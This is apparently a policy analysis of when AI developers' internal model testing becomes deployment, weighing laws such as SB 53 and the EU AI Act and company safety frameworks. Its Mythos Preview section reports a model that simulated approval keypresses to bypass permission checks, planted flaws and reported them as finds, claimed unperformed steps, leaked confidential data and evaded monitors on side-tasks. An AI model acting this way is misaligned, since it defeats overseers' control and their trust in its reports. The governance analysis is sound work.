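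Safety staff may want wider use as much as product teams do. Realistic tests better show how a model will behave, and the most realistic test is to use it for real work. thezvi, who is sceptical of much of Anthropic's evidence about alignment, still considers pilot use inside the company valuable if the company monitors it properly.

### Mythos Preview from February to April

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could therefore go straight into agentic coding tools, including those in "auto mode", which lets an agent act without asking for approval at each step. Anthropic had no separate check between training a model and connecting it to the company's systems.

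Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review during which the company kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code and gave it only to a small testing group. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. They checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, how well it could evade safeguards, and how much reasoning it could do without writing any of it down. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys. The team also replayed a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents and monitored how the new model handled them.

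A model may behave better than usual when it detects a test, so the team also tested a version that it had altered to suppress this awareness. The precaution was reasonable, since Anthropic later examined the model's internal activity and found, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, evidence of unstated reasoning by the model about whether it was being tested.

The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, or submitted proofs it knew were wrong. Research leaders considered the recommendation and then opened the model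 to agentic use.

Staff came to use the model "quite broadly", as Anthropic put it, often letting it do more, with less human supervision, than earlier models. Over the following weeks the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents. After being blocked from turning off permission checks, one early version started a second agent and wrote a script that simulated a keypress whenever that agent needed a person's approval. When asked to find security flaws in software, early versions occasionally added flaws to it in an isolated test environment and then reported them as discoveries. Several versions, including the final one, very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, to show it to colleagues.

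Anthropic is fairly confident that the worst of these incidents were reckless attempts to finish a user's task, and that the model had no hidden goal. Nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, so staff received the riskiest versions first. The company acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them, and that the 24-hour window missed the most concerning behaviours.

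Anthropic gives several explanations. Its automated testing tool struggles to imitate very long sessions, a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work, and a single day of testing encourages people to look for blatant failures. Another likely cause is that test environments are too tidy. The model tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked access it needed, or when a bug or an outage blocked its work. These problems are routine in an ordinary office, but a tester has to think of them in advance.

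The behaviour was also very rare. In Anthropic's monitoring, attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single responses from the model), and clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data sharing in fewer than one in 500,000. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour even once, testers need about 30,000 completions at the first rate and about 1.5 million at the second. A program could produce that many short answers in a day, but not that many long, realistic work sessions.

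Outside partners in small-scale pilots reported no serious alignment incidents. This fits the explanation that the volume of use matters, but the partners also did different work, and Anthropic depended on what they chose to report.

The six weeks between internal access and the announcement were therefore a period of both testing and use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes such periods as weeks or months of "safety testing, evaluation, and iteration". Anthropic says in one place that staff used the model widely late in its development, and in another it attributes staff impressions of the model to people who had been "testing" it in recent weeks.

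Wide internal use of Mythos Preview was both ordinary work and a test, and Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response to what happened during that work. The company needed this evidence because the model scored so highly on many of the objective evaluations that they could no longer measure its limits. It relied partly on reports from internal users, which it calls "inherently subjective". A company in this position gets some of its best evidence about whether broad internal use is safe from that use itself. It can reduce the danger by widening access in stages and watching each stage closely, but it can't get all the evidence beforehand.

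Outsiders could not follow this at the time. Anthropic published a Risk Report in February, the month staff received Mythos Preview, but the most capable model it discussed was Claude Opus 4.6.

### What the August Risk Report adds

Anthropic said it would repeat the pre-internal-deployment review for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on earlier snapshots and run more of them inside the agentic tools that staff use. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) called the new check an important detail that others had overlooked.

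Anthropic devotes about a page of its August Risk Report to a "pre-internal-deployment review process". The page is in the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions. Because the review looks at the model, it would be a poor way to find faults in the arrangements around it, such as the gap in the contractors' filters, which had nothing to do with how the model behaved.

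METR's outside review of the misalignment chapter adds only limited assurance about how well the process works. Jurkovic and colleagues call their assessment "relatively lightweight", and they worked from the written report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not watch a review take place.

Other proposals would go further. Stix and colleagues want companies to test a model for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before any internal use. They also want companies to write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview six weeks after staff got access to the model.

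Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The 90-day limit would not have expired before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so any earlier report would have depended on the company counting a new version as a major update.

### Model 2

Model 2, the more capable of the two unreleased models in the August report, shows how unclear the boundary between testing and use can be. According to Axios, Anthropic describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that come out of its standard research and development, but staff use it heavily for coding and agentic work. That use is broad internal deployment, even though the description suggests research access. The word "exploratory" fits Model 1 better, since Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy it widely even inside the company.

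thezvi reports that Anthropic calls Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of ability its lead was only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately gave Model 2 less training in general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, it is an exploratory version that happens to be best at exactly the work the company most wants done.

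The Next Web reports that Model 2 has not been through the full suite of tests that Anthropic runs before deployment. Most of these tests exist to protect the public, and Anthropic has no plans to release the model, which could explain the omission. But heavy agentic use also endangers the company's own systems and future models. Experience with Mythos Preview suggests that a shorter review in place of the full suite could miss rare behaviour in long sessions.

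There are good arguments in Anthropic's favour. The August report focuses its misalignment analysis on Model 2 and Mythos 5 and describes how the company monitors internal use, so Model 2 has had much more scrutiny than most companies' internal models. Anthropic also judges the improvement to be smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which makes an unpleasant surprise less likely. But much of this reassurance depends on Model 2 behaving like earlier Claude models, an assumption thezvi states openly when accepting one of the company's main claims. The report, published on 14 August, also covers events only up to 15 July, so it leaves out the month of heavy use before publication.

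### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's best-documented decisions came after staff had started using a model. It paused internal access to its model for long tasks when problems appeared, and it later confined work on Astra to research environments with higher security. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI quarantined the internal research model at the centre of its security incident this summer. It also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

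These decisions to move a model from wider use back towards research access each had a date and a person responsible, but moves towards wider use often have neither. A company usually notices that it depends on a model only when it has to withdraw the model.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that apply before internal use as well. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covered internal agents that substantially advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given use of a model is safe enough.

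A safety case requires more of a company than a 24-hour search for serious faults, because the company has to show why the use is safe. But "large-scale" is hard to apply to gradual adoption, since a pilot group that grows by 20% a week has no obvious day on which it becomes large. Anthropic's trigger, connecting the model to agentic internal tools, is much easier to date, and it applies to every new model the company plans to use this way.

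### Markers of the crossing

Three possible signs that testing has become use are the purpose of a session, whether anyone keeps and uses its output, and whether work would stop if the company withdrew access. In the cases above, these signs often lead to different conclusions.

| Case | Purpose | Output kept and used? | Would work stop without it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted evaluation | Testing | Only the scores | No |
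| Replayed coding requests in the 24-hour review | Testing | Presumably not | No |
| Researcher's trial that fixes her own script | Both | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview after 24 February | Both | Yes | Some would probably slow down |
| Model 2 | Mostly ordinary work | Yes | Some would probably slow down |

Purpose is the weakest marker for separating testing from everyday use, because a person can have both purposes at once and only that person knows which matters more. If a rule permitted testing and banned other use, staff could comply by filling in a form that called their session a test. Some of those forms would be accurate, since almost any use of a new model teaches its developer something.

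It is easier to check whether a company keeps the model's output. If the company tagged each code change with the model that wrote it, an auditor could check when a new model's first change entered a shared codebase. Records of the test itself must not count as kept output, because evaluators always keep their scores. Training data should count, because a company might save transcripts from a trial and train the next version on them, so the trial would shape a model without changing any code.

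This marker picks up use very early, since a single script repaired by the model would count. Early detection is probably an advantage for a powerful model, because one change in the wrong place can do a lot of damage. The marker's main gap is advice, because someone who follows a model's recommendation may leave no trace of it in any file.

The withdrawal marker detects reliance, which comes much later. Engineers sometimes switch off a service to find out what depends on it, and a company could do the same with a new model for a day. It would find teams that could no longer work without the model, and automatic jobs that everyone had forgotten. Staff would complain about the lost time, and a company in a close race might refuse to try it.

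A yes-or-no version of this marker would also be misleading, because staff can usually fall back on an older model. When OpenAI restricted Astra, extra computing for other models made up most of the difference. Someone who asked only whether work had stopped would conclude that nobody had relied on Astra. It would be better to measure how much the work slowed and which jobs failed altogether.

Charnock and colleagues propose disclosure questions, but none directly covers kept output or withdrawal. The closest is about which tasks internal models do, since a developer that lists "training data generation" in effect discloses that it keeps the output.

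Testing becomes use over a period that starts with kept output and ends with withdrawal. If a rule needs one date, the best choice is probably when a model first gets access to the company's shared tools, which is where Anthropic placed its review. An administrator has to make that connection, and a log can record it. The rule would miss a researcher who builds a private tool around the model, so the company would also need to record direct access. That date would also be too late for a model that is dangerous without any tools, such as one that can give a malicious employee useful help with a weapon.

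### Harm during testing

Internal tests can be unsafe. Evaluators often use helpful-only versions, so a tester may have a more dangerous model than any other employee. In cybersecurity tests, evaluators ask the model to attack targets, and the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's internal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions during both evaluations and internal use, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far.

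In a scripted test, evaluators know in advance what the model will try to do, and they can isolate the machine, limit the running time and record every step. These precautions become harder to keep up as tests become more realistic, because a long task with live tools and an internet connection needs much the same access as ordinary work. A company therefore has to monitor such a test as closely as everyday use, even where a legal research exemption would require less monitoring.

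## Where laws and company policies draw the line

Some rules on internal use apply from a model's first use, some apply once use becomes heavy, and others depend on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. One rule can therefore apply to a model while another does not.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Under its definition, to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party, so a developer owes the public no transparency report on a model that stays inside the company. The law deals with internal use through separate duties for large frontier developers. Kwon and Casper identify four:

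- The developer's published safety framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
- The developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Every quarter, it must send regulators a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
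- When it reports a safety incident, it must note whether the incident involved internal use.

Only the duty to review assessments depends on the word "extensively". Ten testers questioning a model on isolated machines still counts as internal use, so on a plain reading the other three duties apply. But the quarterly summaries describe assessments the developer has made, so a developer that decides its use isn't yet extensive and puts off the review may have little to summarise.

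The statute doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to the duration or amount of use, how deeply the company has integrated the model, or how far staff rely on its output. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes Model 2 as "heavily used internally", which must surely count on any of these meanings. The start of extensive use is harder to date for Mythos Preview, because a lawyer could argue for 24 February, when staff got access, or for some day in March, when many of them had taken it up.

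A rule based on how extensively a model is used can completely miss how much the model is able to affect. The most awkward case for such a rule is the Anthropic employee whose agent deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster, since one person running one task is not extensive use in any ordinary sense.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on a product team may be the first to notice that a trial meant to be limited has spread to half the company, but may not be protected by this provision.

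### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, and they also use the word "extensively" without defining it.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. It does require large developers to file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. These filings give the state a list of companies, but not of the models they use internally.

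The Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company whose staff use a model in a New York office would struggle to argue that the model doesn't operate in part in the state. It could avoid this by denying those staff access, so the location of users matters as well as their number.

### Two readings of the EU AI Act

Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, and lawyers can read it as either covering or excluding it. The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models, but the agents and assistants that companies build on them are AI systems.

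Pistillo details the argument that the Act covers internal systems. The Act applies to providers "putting into service AI systems" in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that gives its new coding agent to engineers in its Paris office for coding appears to meet that definition.

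Pistillo describes three other ways the Act could apply to internal use. If staff in the EU use an internal system, the company could count as a "deployer", which the Act defines as someone using a system under its own authority. The Act could also apply if the company ran the system in another country and its EU staff used the results. The weakest argument is that internal use counts as "placing on the market". European Commission guidelines support this by listing use "for internal processes" as an example, but Pistillo doubts that the phrase can naturally be read so broadly.

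The case that the Act covers internal use is weaker for the models themselves. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the market, with no mention of those it puts into service. Its definition also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a narrow reading, the obligations for general-purpose models don't apply to a frontier model that never leaves the company, however many staff use it.

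Supporters of the broad reading answer by citing Recital 97, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of the Act that help explain its articles but can't override them. Under it, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Internal agents nearly always combine a model with tools and permissions, so most internal deployments of frontier models would qualify. Pistillo adds that under the narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but exempt the most capable ones.

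But the same recital also helps a company that wants to stay outside the Act. It exempts a company's own model used for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product" or service to others, provided that the use doesn't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, though it may be the best argument on the other side. The exemption would easily cover an assistant that answers staff questions about holiday leave, but not an agent that maintains the code behind a public chatbot. A research agent that helps build future models is a harder case, because the company could say that today's products would work without it. The Commission or a court would have to decide whether "essential" refers to the current product or the next one.

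The broad reading seems more persuasive for systems than for models, and the publications supporting it are not all independent. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, but it summarises the memorandum that became Pistillo's chapter. Kwon and Casper also rely on that memorandum for their analysis of the Act. Pistillo and Apollo Research both call the matter an open question.

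The answer matters most for models that a company never releases. Once a model is within the Act, its developer must manage the most serious risks over the "entire model lifecycle", including before release. A developer that plans to launch in Europe therefore has a reason to assess the model while it is still internal. If the narrow reading is right, a developer that uses its strongest model only internally has no such duty for that model.

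### What counts as exempt research

Two exemptions cover research, but neither matches what AI companies mean by the word. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems only if the company built them, and uses them, for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a system is in service. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction based on scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can run at factory scale.

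Some AI research passes both tests. Researchers train "model organisms", small models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden backdoor, to study how the flaw behaves. Others train models purely to learn how neural networks compute their answers. But most of what AI companies call research is product-oriented, such as making graphics chips run more efficiently or improving the training method for the next commercial model.

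The analogy with chemicals has limits. Nobody has proposed an equivalent of the tonne for AI, and some purely scientific projects are very large, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. EU data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose alone is an unreliable test too, because a finding about how networks learn may be used in a product a year later.

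If a company builds a specialized scientific tool around a general model, the tool might be exempt even though the model inside it is not, because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models". A helpful-only version of a commercial model, which a few evaluators use to study biological risk, could be such a case.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) instead concerns models that do scientific work. Scripted evaluations would normally qualify under Article 2(8), and so would Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. The exemption for a model should end once the company opens it to staff for ordinary work.

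A snapshot probably enters service when staff first use it for its intended purpose, even if a newer version is still in training. A company could instead call this use part of development, which the law allows before a system enters service. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider intended, as shown in documents such as instructions and technical files, so a developer that describes every early version as a test has some influence over when its own obligations start.

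Anthropic calls Model 2 "exploratory", but that label wouldn't be enough to exempt it under Article 2(6), because staff use it for everyday engineering. Whether the Act applies to Model 2 would still depend on who uses it in the EU and on the argument about Recital 97.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it will meet their obligations under the Act. Of these rules, Measure 7.1 comes closest to requiring companies to report what a model does internally. Signatories must describe in a Model Report how they have used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". That wording covers several of the privileged tasks on Charnock and colleagues' list.

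The measure also requires companies to describe the versions of the model that they sell "and/or use", and how the safeguards differ between them. Taken literally, this wording would cover an internal version without the public filters. A regulator could then learn from an accurate description that staff had a less restricted model than customers.

Measure 7.6 requires an update when a model's capabilities change materially, and its examples include "access to additional tools" and an increase in the computing the model uses to produce answers. Because new tools can trigger an update, the measure covers growth in a model's reach, which a count of users would not show. But the company judges whether a change is material, so an agent could gain one tool a week for a year without any single addition requiring an update.

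Kwon and Casper also note that a company has to write a Model Report only if it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mostly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their view that Recital 97 brings most internal models within the Act by deeming them to be on the market, because a Model Report should then be due as well. The Code's best provisions on internal use therefore depend on the same disputed recital.

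### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and changes often. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones.

An internal model is covered if Anthropic decides that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. Covered models include, "at a minimum", any model the company is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". That minimum has had little effect so far, because Anthropic's own measurements in August found no fully autonomous research tasks. The August report included Model 2 anyway. Anthropic can also include models voluntarily without extending its commitments.

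Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff start using the day after that date could therefore go unmentioned for about seven months. To shorten the gap, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly.

The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, not from the first use, and outsiders can't check the date of a decision made in a meeting. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview and Anthropic had made its determination on 24 February, when staff got access, the analysis would have been due by 26 March. The system card, published on 7 April, would have been 12 days late. If Anthropic had made the determination on 8 March, the same publication would have been on time.

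Another part of the policy comes closer to grading access. Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong safety argument once its AI systems are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and to deceive. This test combines reliance, access and autonomy, but gives no numbers for "highly", "extensive" or "moderate". It also leaves out the number of users, which is defensible for this danger because one user can start thousands of agents.

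The policy's most precise threshold concerns automated AI research. AI would cross it by becoming able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by doubling the pace of progress. To illustrate doubling, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which computing power for training grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

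Those numbers measure what models can do and how fast the field is moving, not how widely a company has opened a model to its staff. A company could hand over much of its research to AI before the pace doubled. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

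At this threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing internal models. Few other provisions address the danger posed by a small group of insiders. But this is one of Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, which describe what it thinks every developer should do, and the company says it can't commit to following them alone.

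The policy's one headcount is for readers of Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports, which the company has promised since July to share with at least 200 employees. Before that, it promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a minimally redacted version.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies also draw the line by what a model can do. According to Pistillo, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) commits the company to evaluating "the ability of an AI system to accelerate AI research", including research that makes the system itself more capable. The framework's coverage of internal agents also depended on whether they substantially advanced the frontier, not on how many staff had access to them.

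Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, also from 2025, has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one if it could substantially accelerate AI progress "from historical rates". It reaches the higher one if it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at a roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean a single team, whichever is easiest to replace, or every such team. Models would reach the threshold years earlier under the first reading than under the second, or at least some months earlier at the present pace.

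A company can test whether a model reaches a capability threshold before giving staff access, and managers cannot avoid the threshold by keeping a pilot small. But capability thresholds are a poor guide to access, because a model above the threshold might be confined to a laboratory while one just below it runs the company's infrastructure. DeepMind partly combines capability and deployment criteria, since it reviews safety cases for large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its research thresholds.

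Meta's definition of internal deployment covers "models that are exclusively available to Meta personnel" (quoted by Pistillo from version 2 of the company's Advanced AI Scaling Framework). It clearly includes a model that only employees can use, but contractors might or might not count as "personnel". A public model with extra permissions inside the company would not qualify, because it is not exclusive to Meta personnel. The definition also doesn't grade access, so a model available to ten researchers gets the same label as one available to the entire workforce.

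### Words without numbers

The table compares the words that do most to decide whether internal use triggers a duty, or counts as internal deployment at all.

| Text | Key words | Criteria they touch | Number attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | "use it extensively internally" | Possibly users, volume, duration and reliance | None |
| EU AI Act | "for own use in the Union" | Users, by location | None needed; first use is enough |
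| EU Code of Practice | "access to additional tools" | Reach | None; the company judges what is material |
| Anthropic's policy | "large-scale, fully autonomous research" | Autonomy and type of work | None for scale |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "large-scale" internal deployment | Probably volume | None |
| Meta's framework | "exclusively available to Meta personnel" | Users | None |

One advantage of vague wording is that it lets a regulator object to arrangements that nobody foresaw. If California had defined "extensively" in 2025 as use by more than 500 employees, the definition would already be out of date, because a dozen researchers can now run more copies of a model than 500 people could talk to. A company could also avoid the definition by limiting use to 499 employees.

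Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. Early versions of its policy set precise testing rules, such as how much computing power evaluators should use to bring out a model's abilities. In 2024 the company replaced several of these rules with general requirements, explaining that specific methods may become outdated and that testing every three months had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of better ones.

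The same history also shows that a numeric deadline makes a breach easy to identify. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that in the policy's first year it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The delay was harmless, and Anthropic says it produced better tests, but both the company and readers of the page could see that it had broken a rule. Nobody could publish a similar admission about "extensively", because the term doesn't set a date from which to count the days.

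The main objection to vagueness is that it leaves unclear when the duty begins. An employee can't report a breach without knowing that date, and a company asked by a regulator why it held no review in March may answer that use became extensive only in April. The company is also the first, and often the only, party to interpret "extensive". At Anthropic, the staff member responsible for the policy makes the "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Careless developers, who need the rule more than cautious ones, will interpret it more loosely and start later.

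Kwon and Casper describe a similar trade-off. Laws could use functional triggers, such as whether a company relies on a system for consequential work, whether the system reaches sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These triggers target the uses that matter but depend on companies' own reports. Mechanical triggers, such as a threshold on the total computing a model has used to produce answers, are easier to verify and harder to game, but they might catch a harmless chatbot and miss a dangerous agent.

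A rule can combine a vague standard with a specific minimum. Anthropic's phrase "at a minimum" does this, so some cases always count and others may. Lawmakers could keep the word "extensively" and add that use is always extensive once a model can, for example, change production code without a person's approval. Careless companies then couldn't dispute the date their use became extensive, and "extensively" would still cover anything the minimum missed.

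SB 53 and the RAISE Act already require developers to state in their frameworks how they decide when a model has been "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Requiring them to define extensive use as well would be another partial remedy. Each company could pick its own definition, but would have to publish it and keep to it.

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in frontier AI regulation. The first is scope ambiguity, where a company can't be sure, or can pretend not to be sure, that a rule covers its internal use. Undefined words, research exemptions and narrow definitions of deployment all contribute to it. The clearest example is a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of very large systems to give the government code, training data and model weights on request. But it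 defines deployment as release "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on deploying without complying would not apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody.

The second gap is that a model can change after it is assessed. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then alters every day in February, by training it on private code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although the company could truthfully describe each change as minor. An assessed internal model can also fork into several versions, each adapted by a different team. A quarterly summary may therefore be out of date before the regulator reads it.

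The quarterly schedule is still better than a single check at release, and Kwon and Casper call it the most frequent among the rules they studied. But if a company keeps a model internal for six weeks before launch, that whole period can fall between two summaries.

The third gap is a lack of information. When a product is public, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. An internal model gets none of this scrutiny, so a regulator depends on what the company reports. The government may need to know a model's abilities and uses to establish that a law applies, but be unable to demand those facts until it has done so. New York's register lets regulators find the companies, but not their internal models.

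Even where reports are compulsory, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law provides a way to check that the summaries are accurate. Kwon and Casper note that other industries are supervised more closely. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. They suggest that penalties could include fines tied to revenue, a ban on public releases until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. But penalties work only if someone detects the violation, and the company's own staff are the most likely to do so.

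The lack of information seems the most serious of the three gaps. A clear definition of "extensively" would do little good if nobody outside the company could find out how it used its models. A regulator with good information could work with a poor definition and improve it over time.

### A risk assessment for each new internal deployment

The first of Amodei's five principles for US legislation would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins using a new frontier model internally. Anthropic had long supported such assessments for models that companies sell. The other four principles cover testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

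Under the proposal, the duty would begin as soon as a company started using a model internally, so the company wouldn't have to decide whether its use had become extensive. Under SB 53, a model can spread from one team to the next for weeks before its developer concludes that it owes a review. The proposal would also cover models that a company never intends to release, whether or not the EU decides that its own Act covers them.

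It would do less to close Kwon and Casper's second gap, since an assessment on the first day covers only the tools and users in place that day. It would also lead to disputes over which models count as new. Companies may give staff a fresh snapshot every week. Fully assessing each one would waste effort, but exempting minor versions would let the company decide which ones were minor, just as Anthropic decides which models are advanced enough for its 14-day waiting period.

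## Combining the criteria into a grade and checking it

Even if every new internal model got a risk assessment on its first day, as Amodei proposes, someone would still have to decide which deployments need the closest attention afterwards. They might have to compare a deployment where two researchers run powerful agents to one where a large workforce uses a chatbot. The example below has scores for users, reach, autonomy and duration for four deployments. The scales and deployments are invented.

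### A worked example

Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 3. "Shared systems" are the code, data, clusters and services that other staff depend on.

| Score | Users | Reach | Autonomy | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Up to 20 people | Text only, no tools | Stops after every reply | Up to 14 days |
| 1 | 21 to 100 | Reads company files, or runs code on an isolated machine | Works unsteered for up to an hour | 15 to 45 days |
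| 2 | 101 to 1,000 | Proposes changes to shared systems, and a person approves each one | Over an hour, up to a day | 46 to 90 days |
| 3 | Over 1,000 | Changes shared systems without approval, or can copy model weights | Over a day | Over 90 days |

The user score counts everyone who can start the model, including contractors and outside testers. The autonomy score depends on the model's longest run without human steering. Duration is measured from the first time anyone uses the model.

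Four deployments serve as examples. In the chat trial (A), 12 researchers have spent ten days questioning a model that has no tools. The training agents (B) change training code without approval and run for days at a time, and two researchers have used them for five days. The staff assistant (C) is a chatbot without tools that has been available to 3,000 employees for 120 days. The coding agents (D) have worked for 200 engineers over 30 days. They run for up to an hour at a time, and a person reviews every change.

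| Deployment | Users | Reach | Autonomy | Duration | Sum | Highest score | Reach × autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Chat trial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Training agents | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C. Staff assistant | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| D. Coding agents | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the scores gives the training agents, the staff assistant and the coding agents the same grade, though they have very little in common. Many other combinations of scores would get this grade too, because 44 of the 256 possible profiles of four scores from 0 to 3 add up to 6.

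The tie also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Nobody can show that the step from reach 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. If the top level of reach were worth 5 points instead of 3, the training agents would total 8 and come first.

Taking the highest score avoids adding scores that measure different things, but it treats a 3 for users as being as bad as a 3 for reach, and it gives the training agents and the staff assistant the same grade. The grade also can't rise once any score reaches 3, so it would stay the same even if the company gave the training agents to all 3,000 employees.

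Multiplying reach by autonomy has a better rationale, at least for accidents and sabotage. Wide permissions are less dangerous if a person sees every step, and an agent that works alone for days can't break much on an isolated machine. The training agents score 9 and the coding agents 2, but the staff assistant and the chat trial both score 0. A model that could change production systems but stopped after every reply would also score 0, even though a single reply might delete a cluster's jobs. Adding 1 to both reach and autonomy before multiplying would fix this by giving that model a 4. The staff assistant and the chat trial would still tie, because the formula doesn't include the number of users.

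The right rule depends on the danger. For accidents and sabotage, the training agents are clearly the worst case. For misuse by an employee who wants help with a weapon, the staff assistant is worse, because 3,000 people can question it and it needs no tools to answer. For concentration of power, the user score should count in reverse, which puts the training agents first again. The coding agents never come first but come second for both sabotage and misuse, so a company that looked only at the worst case for each danger might overlook them.

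A profile such as (0, 3, 3, 0) keeps all of this information and still allows some firm comparisons. The coding agents score higher than the chat trial on every criterion, so any rule in which higher scores mean more risk will rank them higher. The other three deployments can't be ordered this way, so grading them with a single number would impose a ranking that their profiles don't support.

A law needs a trigger and a busy board won't study profiles, but neither problem requires a single number, because a trigger can use several rules at once. A company might have to do a full review if reach times autonomy is at least 6, or if more than 1,000 people can use a model with dangerous abilities. The training agents would need a review immediately, and the staff assistant would need one only if its model was dangerous.

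### Capability as a fifth score

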